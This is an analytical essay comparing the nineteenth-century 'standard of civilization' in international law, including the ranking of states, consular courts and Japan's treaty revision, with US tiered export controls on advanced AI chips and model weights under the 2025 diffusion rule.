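# The standard of civilization in international law and tiered access to advanced AI

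## The two systems and the question of whether they are alike

The standard of civilization was a test that nineteenth-century European and American jurists applied to states outside the West. The Western powers judged whether a state's government, law and customs met the standard, and a state that met it became their full legal equal. Since 2025 the United States has sorted countries and companies into classes that determine who may obtain the most advanced chips and models for artificial intelligence (AI). For part of June 2026 it also sorted individual foreigners this way. Some critics see this as a new legal hierarchy. Judging whether it resembles the old one requires some terms from international law and computing.

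### Sovereignty, recognition and legal equality

A state is sovereign when it holds final legal authority over its own territory and answers to no outside government for how it uses that authority. Much of this authority concerns ordinary business, such as setting tariffs, trying people for crimes committed in the territory, and deciding what may leave through its ports. Recognition is the act by which one state accepts another as a state, with the rights and duties that international law attaches to statehood. A government can recognise another in a formal declaration or by exchanging ambassadors with it. Legal equality means that these rights are the same for every state, however small or weak. This principle appears in Article 2(1) of the United Nations Charter as "sovereign equality". It has never implied equal power, and a strong state can put heavy pressure on a weak one without denying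 that the two are legally equal.

An essay from HKW, a cultural centre in Berlin, describes how the claimed reach of international law narrowed. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, jurists derived it from natural law and claimed that it bound all peoples. By the end of the nineteenth century, European lawyers held that it applied only among "civilized" Western states, the "family of nations". They treated China and Japan as half inside and many African societies as wholly outside. A people outside lacked sovereign status and had no part in making the rules, yet Western states could treat its resistance to those rules as grounds for war. Nobody wrote down a definitive list of requirements. Barry Buzan, in *The "standard of civilization" as an English school concept* (2014), finds that in practice the measure was whatever forms of government then prevailed in Europe, and that the standard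 was used both to control entry to international society and to justify colonialism. A state could raise its standing, as Japan did when it rebuilt its bureaucracy, army and political system on European models and gradually won acceptance. By Buzan's account, the term fell out of use after 1945, once self-determination had become a right and almost any people could claim a state of its own.

### Chips, training and weights

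A chip is a fingernail-sized piece of silicon that carries billions of microscopic switches. The chips at issue here are mainly graphics processing units, which perform many calculations at once and which companies install by the thousand in data centres. An AI model is a program made up of a long series of mathematical operations, so the number and speed of the chips matter a great deal.

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule, is a regulation from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. It explains how an AI model is built and run. Developers first design the model's architecture, meaning which operations it performs and in what arrangement, and write it as code. At this point its output is close to meaningless. They then train the model by feeding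 it large quantities of data while an algorithm repeatedly scores its output and adjusts its numerical settings, called model weights, until the output improves. Running the finished model is a separate activity, in which a user enters text or an image and the program applies its operations, with the weights now fixed, to produce an answer.

Training a leading model takes a very large cluster of chips working together. Running a model for a modest number of users takes far fewer, although serving a whole country takes many. BIS based the diffusion rule on this difference. The rule allowed exports of small quantities of chips with little more than a notice, and aimed its restrictions at quantities large enough to train the most advanced models.

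Weights raise a different problem because they are a file, which a thief can copy and send anywhere at once. A model's architecture and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, so most of its value is in the weights. Some developers publish their weights ("open-weight" models). Others keep them secret and sell answers over the internet ("closed-weight" models). The diffusion rule controlled only closed weights, and only for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The Carnegie Endowment pointed out in *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025), published the day the rule was released, that no existing model reached the threshold.

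A foreign company or ministry may therefore seek chips, model weights, or only the use of a model that runs on someone else's machines. These give it very different degrees of independence. With chips it can train its own models, and with weights it can run an existing model without asking anyone. If it can only use a supplier's model, it depends on the supplier's continued consent. The diffusion rule placed no new restriction on using models through applications or programming interfaces.

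### Why one government can decide who gets chips

No country makes advanced chips alone. Engineers design them with specialised software, factories print and etch the designs onto silicon with machines that few companies can build, and other firms package and test the chips. Shivam Kumar, a law student at the University of Allahabad, explains in Völkerrechtsblog's *Rationed Intelligence* (2026) that the United States has leverage over this process because the design software is predominantly American and the manufacturing machines depend on American components. Even the machines from ASML, the Dutch company with a monopoly on the lithography equipment that cutting-edge chips require, depend on them. *United States Announces Export Controls*, an account of the US chip restrictions on China, likewise states that every high-end chip in the world is directly or indirectly connected to the United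 States.

US law bases jurisdiction on that connection. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over certain goods made abroad if their makers used US technology, software or equipment. A Taiwanese factory that makes an advanced chip with American tools may need US permission to ship it to a third country, even if no American company takes part in the sale. A firm that ignores the rule risks being put on the Entity List, which cuts it off from American suppliers. Kumar believes that foreign firms comply, whatever they think of the legal claim, because exclusion from the American market would ruin most of them.

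American control over advanced chips is strong but has limits. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States had to negotiate with Japan and the Netherlands to align their controls on chipmaking equipment with its own. The US Bureau of Industry and Security cited credible reports of Chinese companies buying controlled chips through subsidiaries in other countries. American leverage also depends on there being no other seller. US officials argued in January 2025 that China could not yet export AI chips in quantity, and the Carnegie Endowment expected the leverage to erode if China learned to make them at scale.

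### Export licences and the diffusion rule

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient abroad. In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the President power over such exports, which the President exercises mainly through the Commerce Department. According to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the audit office of Congress, Commerce keeps a list of controlled items and may require a licence to export them, re-export them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* explains that weapons exports go through the State Department instead. Advanced chips count as "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military applications, so they fall under Commerce's Bureau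 of Industry and Security.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the exporter has to obtain the licence and that a licensing officer can refuse it. BIS often announces in advance how it is likely to decide. Under a "presumption of denial", it will normally reject an application. A "licence exception" lets a shipment go without an application if the parties meet stated conditions. Because the applicant is a company, the receiving country's government is not formally a party to the application, even where the outcome depends on which country it is.

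The reach of the controls also depends on what counts as an export. Shipping a chip abroad counts, as does sending software code abroad or offering it for download there, but letting a foreigner use a computer over the internet traditionally did not. BIS took that position on cloud computing in a 2009 advisory opinion and kept to it for years, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Under that reading, a Chinese company could rent time in a third country on chips it could not have bought.

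American controls on AI chips began in October 2022 with China and spread a year later to other countries, several of them in the Middle East. These controls were based on the view that even small numbers of chips could help particular foreign militaries. The diffusion rule, which BIS published on 15 January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration, dealt with large quantities. It required a licence to send advanced AI chips, or the weights of the most advanced closed models, anywhere in the world, but varied the requirement by country. Companies from the United States and 18 partners (Tier 1) could generally obtain chips without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain rules. Arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia, together with Macau (Tier 3), stayed under the strict controls already in force. Most other countries (Tier 2) faced a cap of roughly 50,000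 advanced chips each through 2027, though approved companies could obtain more. BIS said it favoured countries whose governments had taken measures against diversion (the passing of technology to forbidden users) and where conditions would encourage firms to use advanced AI in the common security interests of the United States and its allies.

BIS never enforced the tiers. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Commerce Department, by then under the Trump administration, announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. GAO found in May 2026 that the rule was still legally in effect. BIS formally removed most of it on 19 November 2026, in a new rule that also required chip licences for five more countries, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports. Many accounts confuse these dates, including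 Kumar's, which places the formal rescission in May 2025.

### What the charge of a "new standard of civilization" can mean

The phrase was in use well before anyone capped AI chips. Buzan described a debate, already under way in 2014, over whether human rights, democracy, capitalism and possibly environmentalism were becoming a new standard of civilization, which stronger states applied by attaching conditions to what they offered. The HKW essay finds the old structure repeated in pairs such as developed and developing, or civil and rogue. Applying the phrase to AI chips can imply at least three claims, and published criticism of the tiers includes versions of each.

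One claim is that tiered access ranks states. Antonia Hmaidi and Wendy Chang made this point for MERICS, a German institute that studies China, when they wrote that the quotas would divide the world into "the good, the bad and those forced to choose sides". The evidence for such a claim is in legal texts, which show which countries are on each list and the legal consequences of being listed. This evidence is easy to find, but it does little to support a comparison, because governments sort foreign countries all the time for visas, tariffs and arms sales.

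A more specific claim is that the ranking follows Western norms, so a country rises by becoming more like the West. The Carnegie Endowment warned that safeguards American policymakers considered responsible might look to other nations like "the coercive imposition of U.S. values". Testing this claim requires examining the criteria as well as the lists, and checking whether the placement of actual countries fits those criteria, since a government may announce one test and apply another. The initial evidence is mixed. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were in Tier 1, while India and many NATO members were in Tier 2. But a company from a Tier 2 country that wanted approval for larger quantities of chips had to give assurances that it would not use them to violate human rights, for instance through mass surveillance.

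The most serious claim is that tiered access subordinates states, meaning that they lose some authority over their own affairs to a power they cannot hold to account. Kumar comes closest to making this claim, though without using the phrase "standard of civilization". Kumar argues that a Tier 2 country has no international forum in which to contest its classification, no right to an explanation and no appeal, and that the arrangement undermines sovereign equality. Kumar also grants that states have a recognised right to control what leaves their territory. A refusal to sell is an ordinary use of the seller's sovereignty. Showing subordination would require evidence that the terms of sale extend to decisions that belong to the buyer's government, and that the buyer could not reasonably refuse them. The comparable evidence from the nineteenth century is fairly concrete. Foreign consuls tried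 their own nationals on another state's soil, and treaties fixed that state's tariffs.

Before the diffusion rule, the Emirati technology company G42 gave up its holdings in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and took Microsoft as a partner. In return, it gained access to chips from Nvidia, the leading American supplier. One can read this as a bargain that suited both sides or as terms dictated by the only serious seller. Deciding between these readings requires evidence about what else the company and its government could have done, which export regulations don't provide.

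None of these claims entails the others. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Kumar offers as a parallel, ranks states in the sense that it separates nuclear-armed states from the rest, but its upper class includes China and Russia as well as the United States, so Western norms cannot explain the ranking. A government that imposed the same harsh terms on every foreign buyer would subordinate states without ranking them. The diffusion rule's criteria and country lists bear directly on whether the United States ranked states, and by what measure. But BIS never enforced the tiers, so there is almost no record of how they would have affected the countries in them, and anyone arguing subordination has to rely mostly on the controls that did take effect before and after the rule.

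## How jurists ranked states and what each rank meant in law

The nineteenth-century ranks governed dealings between states for decades, unlike the tiers of the diffusion rule. Jurists set out the ranks in treatises, long textbooks that diplomats and judges consulted because no legislature wrote international law. John Westlake counted the opinions of reputable writers as evidence of what states had agreed to, in chapters published in 1894 and reprinted in *The Collected Papers of John Westlake on Public International Law* (1914). Jurists who described the ranks therefore also helped to establish them.

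### From a law for all peoples to a law among members

Until the end of the eighteenth century, most theorists relied on natural law, a body of rules that they thought reason could discover, whether or not any ruler had enacted them. Two of its leading writers, Christian Wolff and Emer de Vattel, argued that nations, like people, are equal by nature, so a small nation has the same rights and duties as a large one. Theorists had no reason to ask which states belonged to the law's community, because every state did. European governments and trading companies made treaties with rulers in most parts of the world. *The Legal Basis of International as Inter-Systemic Relations*, a history of the theory, lists dozens of them, including treaties with Johor in 1606, the Mapuche of Chile in 1641 and the Iroquois in 1666. A universal law did not guarantee mild treatment, however. The Dutch jurist Hugo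 Grotius wrote a legal opinion defending the Dutch East India Company's right to make war.

That question arose with positivism, the theory that law consists of rules someone has actually made or accepted, which in international law meant rules that states had accepted. Westlake allowed that human nature and circumstances might suggest principles, but held that "only the consent of a society can establish rules". He then had to say which states made up the society. He listed all the states of Europe and the Americas and a few Christian states elsewhere, such as Hawaii, Liberia and the Orange Free State, but left out Abyssinia, which was also Christian.

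In this theory, a state's consent did not fully determine which parts of the law applied to it. Westlake argued that a new state that broke away from an old one in Europe or the Americas could not decline the law, because the law had already bound its people when they belonged to the old state. Even if an Asian state consented to the whole of the law, the existing members might admit it to some parts and withhold the rest.

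American writers drew a similar boundary. *American Versions of the International Law of Christendom* (2009), a study of the jurists James Kent and Henry Wheaton, opens with a passage calling the ordinary law of nations "only a particular law, applicable to a distinct set or family of nations". On this view, one law governed the Christian nations of Europe and America, and a very different one governed Muslim nations' dealings with each other and with Christians. Wheaton's *Elements of International Law* spread further than any other American treatise. According to a thesis by Yang Zhuo, the missionary W.A.P. Martin translated it into Chinese in 1864, and the translation did much to bring late imperial China into the Western legal system.

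James Lorimer, the jurist who ranked peoples most explicitly, was not a positivist, so positivism does not fully explain the ranking. He taught at Edinburgh, and the Institut de Droit International's *James Lorimer* (2017) describes the positivism that prevailed in Britain as alien to his subject, the philosophy of law. In *The Institutes of the Law of Nations* (1883), Lorimer defined international law as natural law applied between separate nations. He thought that a community's rights depend on its real powers, so communities with different powers have different natural rights. He regarded equality as a fiction even among European states, though he could see no practical way of replacing it.

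### Three grades of recognition

Lorimer divided humanity into three concentric zones and matched a grade of recognition to each.

| Class | Recognition owed to it | Who belonged to it in 1883 |
|---|---|---|
| Civilised | Plenary political recognition | The states of Europe, their colonies so far as people of European descent lived there, and the independent states of North and South America |
| Barbarous | Partial political recognition | Turkey, Persia and the other separate states of Central Asia, China, Siam and Japan |
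| Savage | Natural, or "mere human", recognition | The rest of mankind |

A state that gave another plenary recognition accepted that the other could perform a state's duties and so could claim a state's rights. It normally also accepted the other's laws and court judgments. A state that gave partial recognition exchanged diplomats with the other government but accepted that government's law only as it applied to its own citizens at home. A people given mere human recognition had no standing as a state. Lorimer thought that natural law still imposed duties towards such peoples but also allowed a civilised nation to act as their guardian and set aside their present wishes. He reasoned that the guardian was carrying out the will they would have once they became civilised.

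Lorimer held that a state deserved full recognition only if it had the will and the power to reciprocate it. He presumed the will unless a state's creed excluded it, and he thought Islam did, because it claimed to be the only channel of God's law. He dismissed as nonsense the suggestion that recognising Muslim states was a question of time, and held that better government at home would not improve Turkey's claim. A Muslim state could therefore rise in his ranking only by abandoning its religion. Japan, by contrast, he thought might have a case after another twenty years of progress.

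European states could lose their place by the same reasoning. A French declaration of 1793 told the republic's generals to spread the revolution by force, and Lorimer considered this a creed that justified other states in withdrawing recognition from France.

Lorimer admitted that each recognising state decided both what the requirements were and whether a claimant met them, and that it could twist both to suit its prejudices. A rejected community could not even protest through diplomats, since it had no diplomatic relations until another state recognised it. He hoped that legal science would narrow this discretion by defining the conditions. He was less sure whose ideals the definition should use, and asked whether Europeans should judge a foreign nation by its progress towards its own ideals.

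### The conditions of admission

Westlake used a test that looked more practical. He set aside the mental and moral character of individuals and asked whether the local people could supply a government under which arriving Europeans could carry on the complex life they had led at home, and under which the natives would be at least as secure as before. He judged that the Asian empires could, provided that Europeans there lived under a partly separate legal system, and that most of the peoples Europeans had met in Africa and America could not. The test replaced Lorimer's theology with a question about institutions, but it judged governments by the needs of European settlers and traders.

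Lassa Oppenheim, whose treatise appeared in 1905, gave the clearest account of how a state joined the family of nations. It had to satisfy three conditions:

1. It was a civilised state in constant intercourse with the existing members.
2. It consented, expressly or tacitly, to follow international law in its future conduct.
3. The existing members consented, expressly or tacitly, to receive it.

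Oppenheim considered a state civilised enough to join the family of nations, whether or not it was Christian, if its government and people could understand the principles of international law and act on them. He counted Japan as a full member and one of the great powers, and Turkey as a member since 1856. He wrote that Persia, Siam, China, Korea and Abyssinia were civilised, but not yet to the necessary degree, so they were inside the family for some purposes and outside it for others. He also wrote that their full admission depended entirely on their own efforts. This contradicts his third condition, under which even a reformed state needed the consent of other states.

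His classifications also did not fit his conditions well. He listed the Congo Free State, the Belgian king's personal colony, as a member since the Berlin Conference of 1884, while Siam and Abyssinia, which had their own governments, were still waiting for admission. The old Christian states of Europe never had to qualify, since the law had developed among them.

The best-known list of requirements is later still. Gerrit Gong reconstructed it from the history for a book published in 1984, and Lyndel Prott's review of *The Standard of 'Civilization' in International Society* (1987) sets it out in full. In its most developed form, the standard required five things of a state:

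1. It guaranteed basic rights, namely life, dignity and property, and freedom of travel, commerce and religion, especially for foreigners.
2. It had an organised bureaucracy that ran the state with some efficiency, and some capacity to organise its own defence.
3. It followed generally accepted international law, including the laws of war, and kept up a system of courts, codes and published laws that gave justice to everyone within its jurisdiction, foreign or native.
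4. It maintained adequate and permanent channels for diplomacy.
5. It broadly conformed to the accepted norms and practices of "civilised" international society. Slavery, polygamy and suttee (the burning of a widow on her husband's funeral pyre) counted as uncivilised.

No treaty or code ever contained this list, so a government preparing for admission had no text to check itself against. Gong also thought the standard was circular, because its norms were those of liberal European civilisation and countries that did not follow them were uncivilised by definition. The existing members did not apply the list to themselves. The United States, for example, held full rank while slavery was still legal there.

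### What a state gained or lost by its rank

Rank mattered most visibly in the courts. A foreigner in a full member state was subject to the local courts, and his own government normally did not intervene if he was treated the same as a native. It could intervene if the courts refused to hear him, delayed without good reason or gave a plainly unjust judgment. Westlake gives the case of Van Bokkelen, an American whom Haiti imprisoned for debt. A Haitian could have gained release by assigning his property to his creditors, but Haitian law in effect denied foreigners that option. The United States objected to the unequal treatment and secured his release, but it did not claim a right to try such cases itself.

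In a partially recognised state, the Western powers did claim that right. Their consuls or special courts heard disputes among their own citizens and, in many cases, disputes between those citizens and local people. Britain regulated its consular courts largely under the Foreign Jurisdiction Act of 1843. Westlake defended the system by arguing that even honest Asian courts would lack the machinery to protect interests that arose from a civilisation unfamiliar to them. But Turkey remained subject to consular jurisdiction after the treaty of 1856 had admitted it to the public law of Europe, and Westlake called this an anomaly.

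Treaties also took away control of tariffs. Britain obtained the Treaty of Nanking from China by threatening to bombard the city, and Prott notes that the treaty fixed Chinese tariffs at low rates and exempted foreigners from Chinese jurisdiction. A government under such a treaty could not raise duties on its own, whether to fund reforms or to protect a new industry.

Lower rank also limited a state's part in diplomacy. By 1883 every state in Europe received Chinese ambassadors, but China had no seat at the congresses where the powers settled common business. Lorimer thought this unjust, and asked on what ground the powers could stop China from bringing its grievance over the British opium trade before other nations. Full members did not have equal influence either. Greece was fully independent in 1881, but it was not a party to the convention that seven powers signed to fix its enlarged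 border with Turkey. Unlike lower-ranked states, however, full members kept their courts and legal standing intact under such pressure.

The lowest-ranked peoples faced the gravest consequences. A power could acquire territory from China or Siam only by conquest or cession (a formal transfer by the government that held it), as it would from a European state. Land whose people Westlake classed as uncivilised was open to occupation, meaning that a European state could gain sovereignty over it by establishing its authority there. He wrote that international law took no account of native sovereignty. He insisted that the inhabitants kept moral rights, but left those rights to the conscience of the state that took over.

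American law already had a version of this doctrine. In *Johnson v. McIntosh* (1823), Chief Justice John Marshall held that discovery gave a European government the sole right, as against other Europeans, to acquire land from the native inhabitants. The inhabitants remained its rightful occupants and could use it as they wished, but they could no longer choose whom to sell it to.

At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, where the powers agreed on rules for claiming the African coast, the American delegate John Kasson proposed also requiring the inhabitants' voluntary consent unless they had provoked the aggression. The chairman replied that this touched on delicate questions, and the conference took no position. Westlake thought the conference was right not to adopt the proposal. He argued that any power could have challenged a rival's agreement with a tribe by disputing who had authority to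 sign or whether the tribe's customs allowed land to change hands at all, and that the rule would have caused the conflicts among the powers that the conference was meant to prevent.

Rank also affected the conduct of war. European states expected to observe the laws of war when fighting an Asian empire, and expected the same in return. Lower-ranked peoples could not count on this treatment. In a 1927 article discussed in *O fardo do homem branco* (Afonso, Marques and Magalhães, 2018), the American army captain Elbridge Colby argued that these laws did not bind a Western commander fighting a people outside the relevant conventions, and that such enemies called for more brutal methods.

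### A disputed sale in a treaty port

Treaty ports were ports opened by treaty to foreign residence and trade. *Universal Prosperity* (Mitchell 2022) describes how the invading Western powers drew up a new legal regime for China between 1858 and 1860. Suppose a British merchant in a port under that regime buys 200 chests of tea from a Chinese dealer and pays a deposit. The dealer delivers the tea, but the merchant says half of it has spoiled, refuses to pay the balance and wants his deposit back.

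Under the usual arrangement, a claimant had to sue in the defendant's court. The dealer, who wants the balance, must therefore sue in a British consular court, where a British official applies British law. The merchant, who wants his deposit back, must sue before a Chinese magistrate under Chinese law. The two courts may disagree about whether the tea was bad. The dealer depends on a foreign official for his money, even though he has never left China. If the merchant ignores a Chinese ruling that he owes the balance, the Chinese authorities cannot enforce it against him.

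Once China is fully recognised and the consular courts are gone, both claims go to the Chinese court, which can settle them together. The merchant's consul may advise him but has no power to judge. If the court believes the dealer's account of the tea on fairly thin evidence, the merchant loses and the British government has no legal ground to complain. It could object only if the court refused to hear him, delayed his case without good reason, or gave a judgment so unjust that civilised states in general would recognise the injustice.

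The merchant may well be worse off after the change, because Chinese procedure would be strange to him and the fears Westlake described were partly genuine. But any trader abroad faces the same risk, and a British merchant in France accepted it as a matter of course.

### How a state without full standing could bind itself

Consular courts and fixed tariffs rested on treaties. The doctrine assumed that some states could not yet understand or apply international law well enough to have full rights under it, yet Western governments held those states to every treaty they signed. If China was considered unfit to exercise full legal rights, it is hard to see why its consent to give them up should have been binding.

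Westlake and Oppenheim treated legal capacity as a matter of degree. Westlake held that the Asian empires could make valid treaties on customs duties or the position of foreigners because they had old and stable institutions, organised force, and leaders who could appreciate the needs of a legal order different from their own, even if foreigners did not trust the local courts. Oppenheim likewise described some states as partly inside the family of nations. Lorimer instead argued that obligations arise when communities knowingly coexist. In his view, recognition defines those obligations but does not create them, so an unrecognised people already has duties under natural law.

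A strict positivist could not borrow Lorimer's answer, and struggled even to explain why treaties bind anyone. *The Legal Basis of International as Inter-Systemic Relations* describes how Karl Magnus Bergbohm tried to explain this in 1876 without deriving the duty to keep agreements from natural law. He came to doubt that treaties meant to lay down general rules were agreements in the proper legal sense.

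Westlake took the idea of limited capacity further, for peoples he called uncivilised, than many colonial agents would have liked. He argued that a tribe could grant only what it understood. He ridiculed an 1890 treaty in which the British South Africa Company had an African ruler, Umtasa, grant it rights to run banks, mint coin and build telephone and electric power systems, because he thought these terms could only have been jargon to Umtasa. He approved of an 1889 British treaty with the Makololo chiefs because it dealt with matters they could understand. The chiefs promised peace, let British subjects hold property under local law, accepted a British official's final decision in disputes, and agreed not to cede territory to another power without British consent.

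A tribe could not lose its independence by signing a paper it did not understand, but this rule gave it no protection because European states could acquire sovereignty without its agreement. Westlake held that a state acquired sovereignty over an uncivilised region by meeting the conditions that civilised states recognised, and that a treaty with the inhabitants was at most useful evidence of decent treatment.

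The answer for the Asian empires is more coherent, since domestic law also recognises partial capacity, in children for example. But domestic law generally does so to protect the weaker party, who may escape a bad bargain. In the treaty ports, a state lost jurisdiction over foreigners because of its supposed incapacity but was still bound by its obligations. The use of force does not explain the difference, since European states also signed treaties after defeat. France gave up its conquests in 1814, but its courts kept their authority over foreigners in France, and it was back among the great powers by 1818. China had no comparable way back, because it could lawfully end the consular courts only with the consent of the governments whose merchants used them, and those governments also judged whether it had become civilised.

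## How four states sought full standing

Jurists around 1900 agreed that a non-European state could join the family of nations, but disagreed about how. Lai (2014), in *Sovereignty and "Civilization"*, cites three English textbook writers. Thomas Walker required "regular recognition" but did not define the term. William Hall thought no express act of accession was necessary. Thomas Lawrence required acceptance by all the existing members, or at least the most important ones. In practice, a government that wanted full standing had to renegotiate its treaties with each Western power. It could consider this work finished once its own courts tried foreigners and it set its own tariffs.

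Most-favoured-nation clauses made it much harder to negotiate an end to consular courts. Such a clause obliges a country to give one treaty partner any advantage that it gives another. If Japan opened its interior to American traders in return for the United States giving up its consular courts, Britain could claim the same access under its own treaty while keeping its courts. A concession by one Western power was therefore worth little until the others made it too.

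### Japan's treaties and the failed talks

In July 1858 Townsend Harris, the American consul, obtained the treaty that set the pattern for Japan. According to *The Revision of Japan's Early Commercial Treaties* (Cortazzi, Hoare and colleagues, 1999), he pressed Japanese officials with reports of what British forces were doing in China. Under the *Treaty of Amity and Commerce* (text in "The World and Japan" Database), American consular courts tried Americans for offences against Japanese and heard Japanese creditors' claims against Americans. An attached schedule fixed the customs duties. Either government could ask for a revision after 4 July 1872, but commissioners from both sides had to agree on any changes, and the treaty gave neither side a right to end it.

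The tariff soon became worse for Japan. The 1858 treaties set duties of 5 per cent on exports, 35 per cent on imported liquor and 20 per cent on most other imports. Britain's envoy secured a 5 per cent duty on cotton and woollen goods, which mattered most to British manufacturers. In 1866 the British minister, Sir Harry Parkes, led the Western envoys in negotiating a new tariff. The *Tariff Convention* in "The World and Japan" Database gives its general basis as 5 per cent on all imports and exports. The new tariff cut the revenue of the shogunate, Japan's military government at the time.

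Western governments had some reason to distrust Japanese courts in 1858. As Cortazzi and colleagues point out, the authorities commonly tortured suspects, and Japan had no properly published criminal or civil code. But the consular courts had problems too. In 1860 the Japanese authorities caught Michael Moss, a British resident, shooting a wild goose outside the Yokohama settlement. The consular court fined him 1,000 dollars and ordered his deportation. Rutherford Alcock, then Britain's senior representative, thought this too lenient and added three months in jail. Moss got away to Hong Kong after five days, sued Alcock there for wrongful imprisonment and won 2,000 dollars. British officials and judges decided everything that followed the arrest, even though the offence took place in Japan.

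The shogunate fell in 1868, and the new imperial government sent a mission abroad under Iwakura Tomomi in December 1871 to study Western politics and explain its wish to revise the treaties. According to Lai, the American secretary of state was sympathetic but did nothing, while the European governments wanted any new advantage Japan gave the Americans, under their most-favoured-nation clauses, and insisted on keeping all their old privileges. At a dinner in Berlin in March 1873, the German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, told the visitors that powerful states used the law of nations when it helped them and preferred military force when it did not.

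In 1878 the United States agreed to give Japan back control of its tariff. The convention, reprinted in the *Directory and Chronicle* for 1886, annulled the 1866 tariff between the two countries, but under Article 10 it would take effect only when Japan had made similar agreements with the other treaty powers. They refused, so the convention never came into force.

Inoue Kaoru, who became foreign minister in 1880, tried to meet the objection to Japanese judges. He proposed that foreign judges sit with Japanese ones in cases involving foreigners, and he offered to open the interior to foreign residence and trade. Egypt already had mixed courts of this kind, and Japanese officials had studied them since the 1870s. A conference of the powers discussed the plan in Tokyo in 1886. The plan collapsed because many Japanese saw foreign judges as a new infringement of the sovereignty that treaty revision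 was supposed to restore. Okuma Shigenobu, a later foreign minister, met the same opposition. A Japanese newspaper published his proposals in 1889 after *The Times* of London had printed them, and the protests ended in a bomb attack on him. By 1890 the Japanese government had withdrawn the offer of foreign judges, arguing that a country with Western-style codes and a parliament did not need them.

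### Changing objections

Japan had by then carried out most of what its critics had asked for. It adopted a constitution on the Prussian model in 1889, opened a parliament in 1890, and drafted codes of criminal, civil and procedural law with foreign experts. British merchants in the treaty ports raised new objections. Cortazzi and colleagues quote a Yokohama newspaper that complained in 1881 that the codes did not include trial by jury, which it credited to Alfred the Great. An Englishman tried in many of the European countries whose law Japan had copied could have made the same complaint. Frederick Dickins, a former Yokohama lawyer, told a congress in London in 1892 that Japan could not be a fully modern state until it gave up the Japanese language. In September 1890 a large public meeting in Yokohama resolved that it was still too soon to end consular jurisdiction.

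The merchants had an obvious interest in this conclusion, since they paid low duties and answered to their own judges. They also feared that a concession in Japan would spread to China, where British interests were much greater. But they did not make the final decision. Some British diplomats had come to think the old system cumbersome, and officials in London wanted access to the Japanese interior, which the treaties closed to ordinary trade. When Britain negotiated in earnest, it did not consult the treaty ports or tell them what it was doing.

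Britain and Japan signed a new treaty in London on 16 July 1894. The text of the *Anglo-Japanese Treaty of Commerce and Navigation* in "The World and Japan" Database shows how carefully Britain staged the end of its jurisdiction in Japan. That jurisdiction would end completely, but not for at least five years, and only after Japan had given a year's notice. Before then Japan had to join the international conventions on industrial property and copyright. It also assured Britain that it would not give notice until the suspended parts of its new legal codes were in force. British subjects gained the right to live, travel and trade anywhere in the country. A protocol kept Japan's duties on the main British exports between 5 and 15 per cent, with cotton cloth at 10 per cent.

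Japan then had to persuade the other powers, some of which made demands unrelated to courts. Ernest Satow, who became British minister in Tokyo in 1895, learned from the Japanese premier, Ito Hirobumi, that France wanted concessions for French products and that France and Germany wanted their citizens to be allowed to own land. In March 1896 a former *Times* journalist told Satow that the Germans would not sign until Japan ordered an ironclad and a cruiser from them. This claim should be treated with some caution because it is second-hand and Satow himself hoped Japan would buy British ships. It fits Cortazzi and colleagues' account of the wider competition for naval orders at the time, in which Germany, France, Italy and the United States all pressed proposals on Ito.

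The British treaty came into force on 17 July 1899, and the French and Austrian ones on 4 August. By then, foreigners in Japan had lived under their own consuls' jurisdiction for 40 years. No rush of arrests followed, and the foreign newspapers carried on as before.

### Conduct in war as evidence

Japan declared war on China on 1 August 1894, about two weeks after signing a new treaty with Britain. The treaty would not take effect for years, and a defeat or a scandal might have given the powers a reason to go back on it. The Japanese government therefore treated the war partly as a chance to show that it could follow international law. The emperor's declaration of war promised to observe international law, and both the army and the navy had legal advisers. Lai describes how two of these advisers, Ariga Nagao and Takahashi Sakue, then published accounts in French, English and German for European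 readers. They listed the wounded Chinese prisoners whom Japanese doctors had treated and the property for which the army had paid, and contrasted this conduct with Chinese soldiers' mutilation of captives. China had no professional international lawyers and published almost nothing in reply.

Those who judged whether Japan was civilised overlooked a great deal. Japanese troops took Port Arthur, on the Chinese coast, on 21 November 1894 and killed many people over the following days. Ariga conceded that about 2,000 people had died and thought 500 of them were non-combatants. Thomas Holland, professor of international law at Oxford, believed that the troops kept murdering civilians, including women and children, for four days after the first. He still concluded that, apart from this "lamentable outburst of savagery", Japan had followed the laws of war in a manner worthy of the most civilised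 nations of Western Europe. Before the war, he had described Japan as "admitted on probation" and China as only a candidate. The Japanese government had his speech translated and gave it to its officers.

Holland's verdict is hard to reconcile with a fixed standard, because the requirements Gong later reconstructed included respect for the laws of war. It makes more sense as a comparison with China, which Holland thought had given no sign of accepting those laws. Japanese writers had encouraged this comparison. Fukuzawa Yukichi, the most influential Japanese author of the period, called the conflict a war between civilisation and barbarism. Shahabuddin (2019), in *The 'Standard of Civilization' in International Law*, argues that Japanese scholars accepted the European standard for instrumental purposes and soon used it to justify an empire of their own. Japan had already tried and failed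 to obtain an unequal treaty from China in 1872 and imposed one on Korea in 1876, before its own treaties were revised.

### What Japan still lacked after 1899

Japan needed another twelve years to gain control of its tariffs. It could now set the duty on many goods, but treaties still fixed the rates on the principal British, French and German exports, and Japan could change those only if the other party agreed. Cortazzi and colleagues suggest that this may have slowed Japanese industrialisation. The 1894 treaty was to run for at least twelve years, and either party could leave at the end of that time by giving a year's notice. UK Parliament's *Treaty of Commerce and Navigation between Great Britain and Japan* records that Japan gave notice on 17 July 1910. Japan obtained tariff autonomy in 1911. By then it had defeated Russia and been Britain's ally for nearly a decade, but it still granted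 Britain some concessions on rates.

The right to end the treaty made this second negotiation very different from the first. Between 1872 and 1894, the old treaties stayed in force while talks failed. In 1910, the existing treaty was due to expire, and Britain had to bargain because Japan would be free to set any tariff it liked without a new one.

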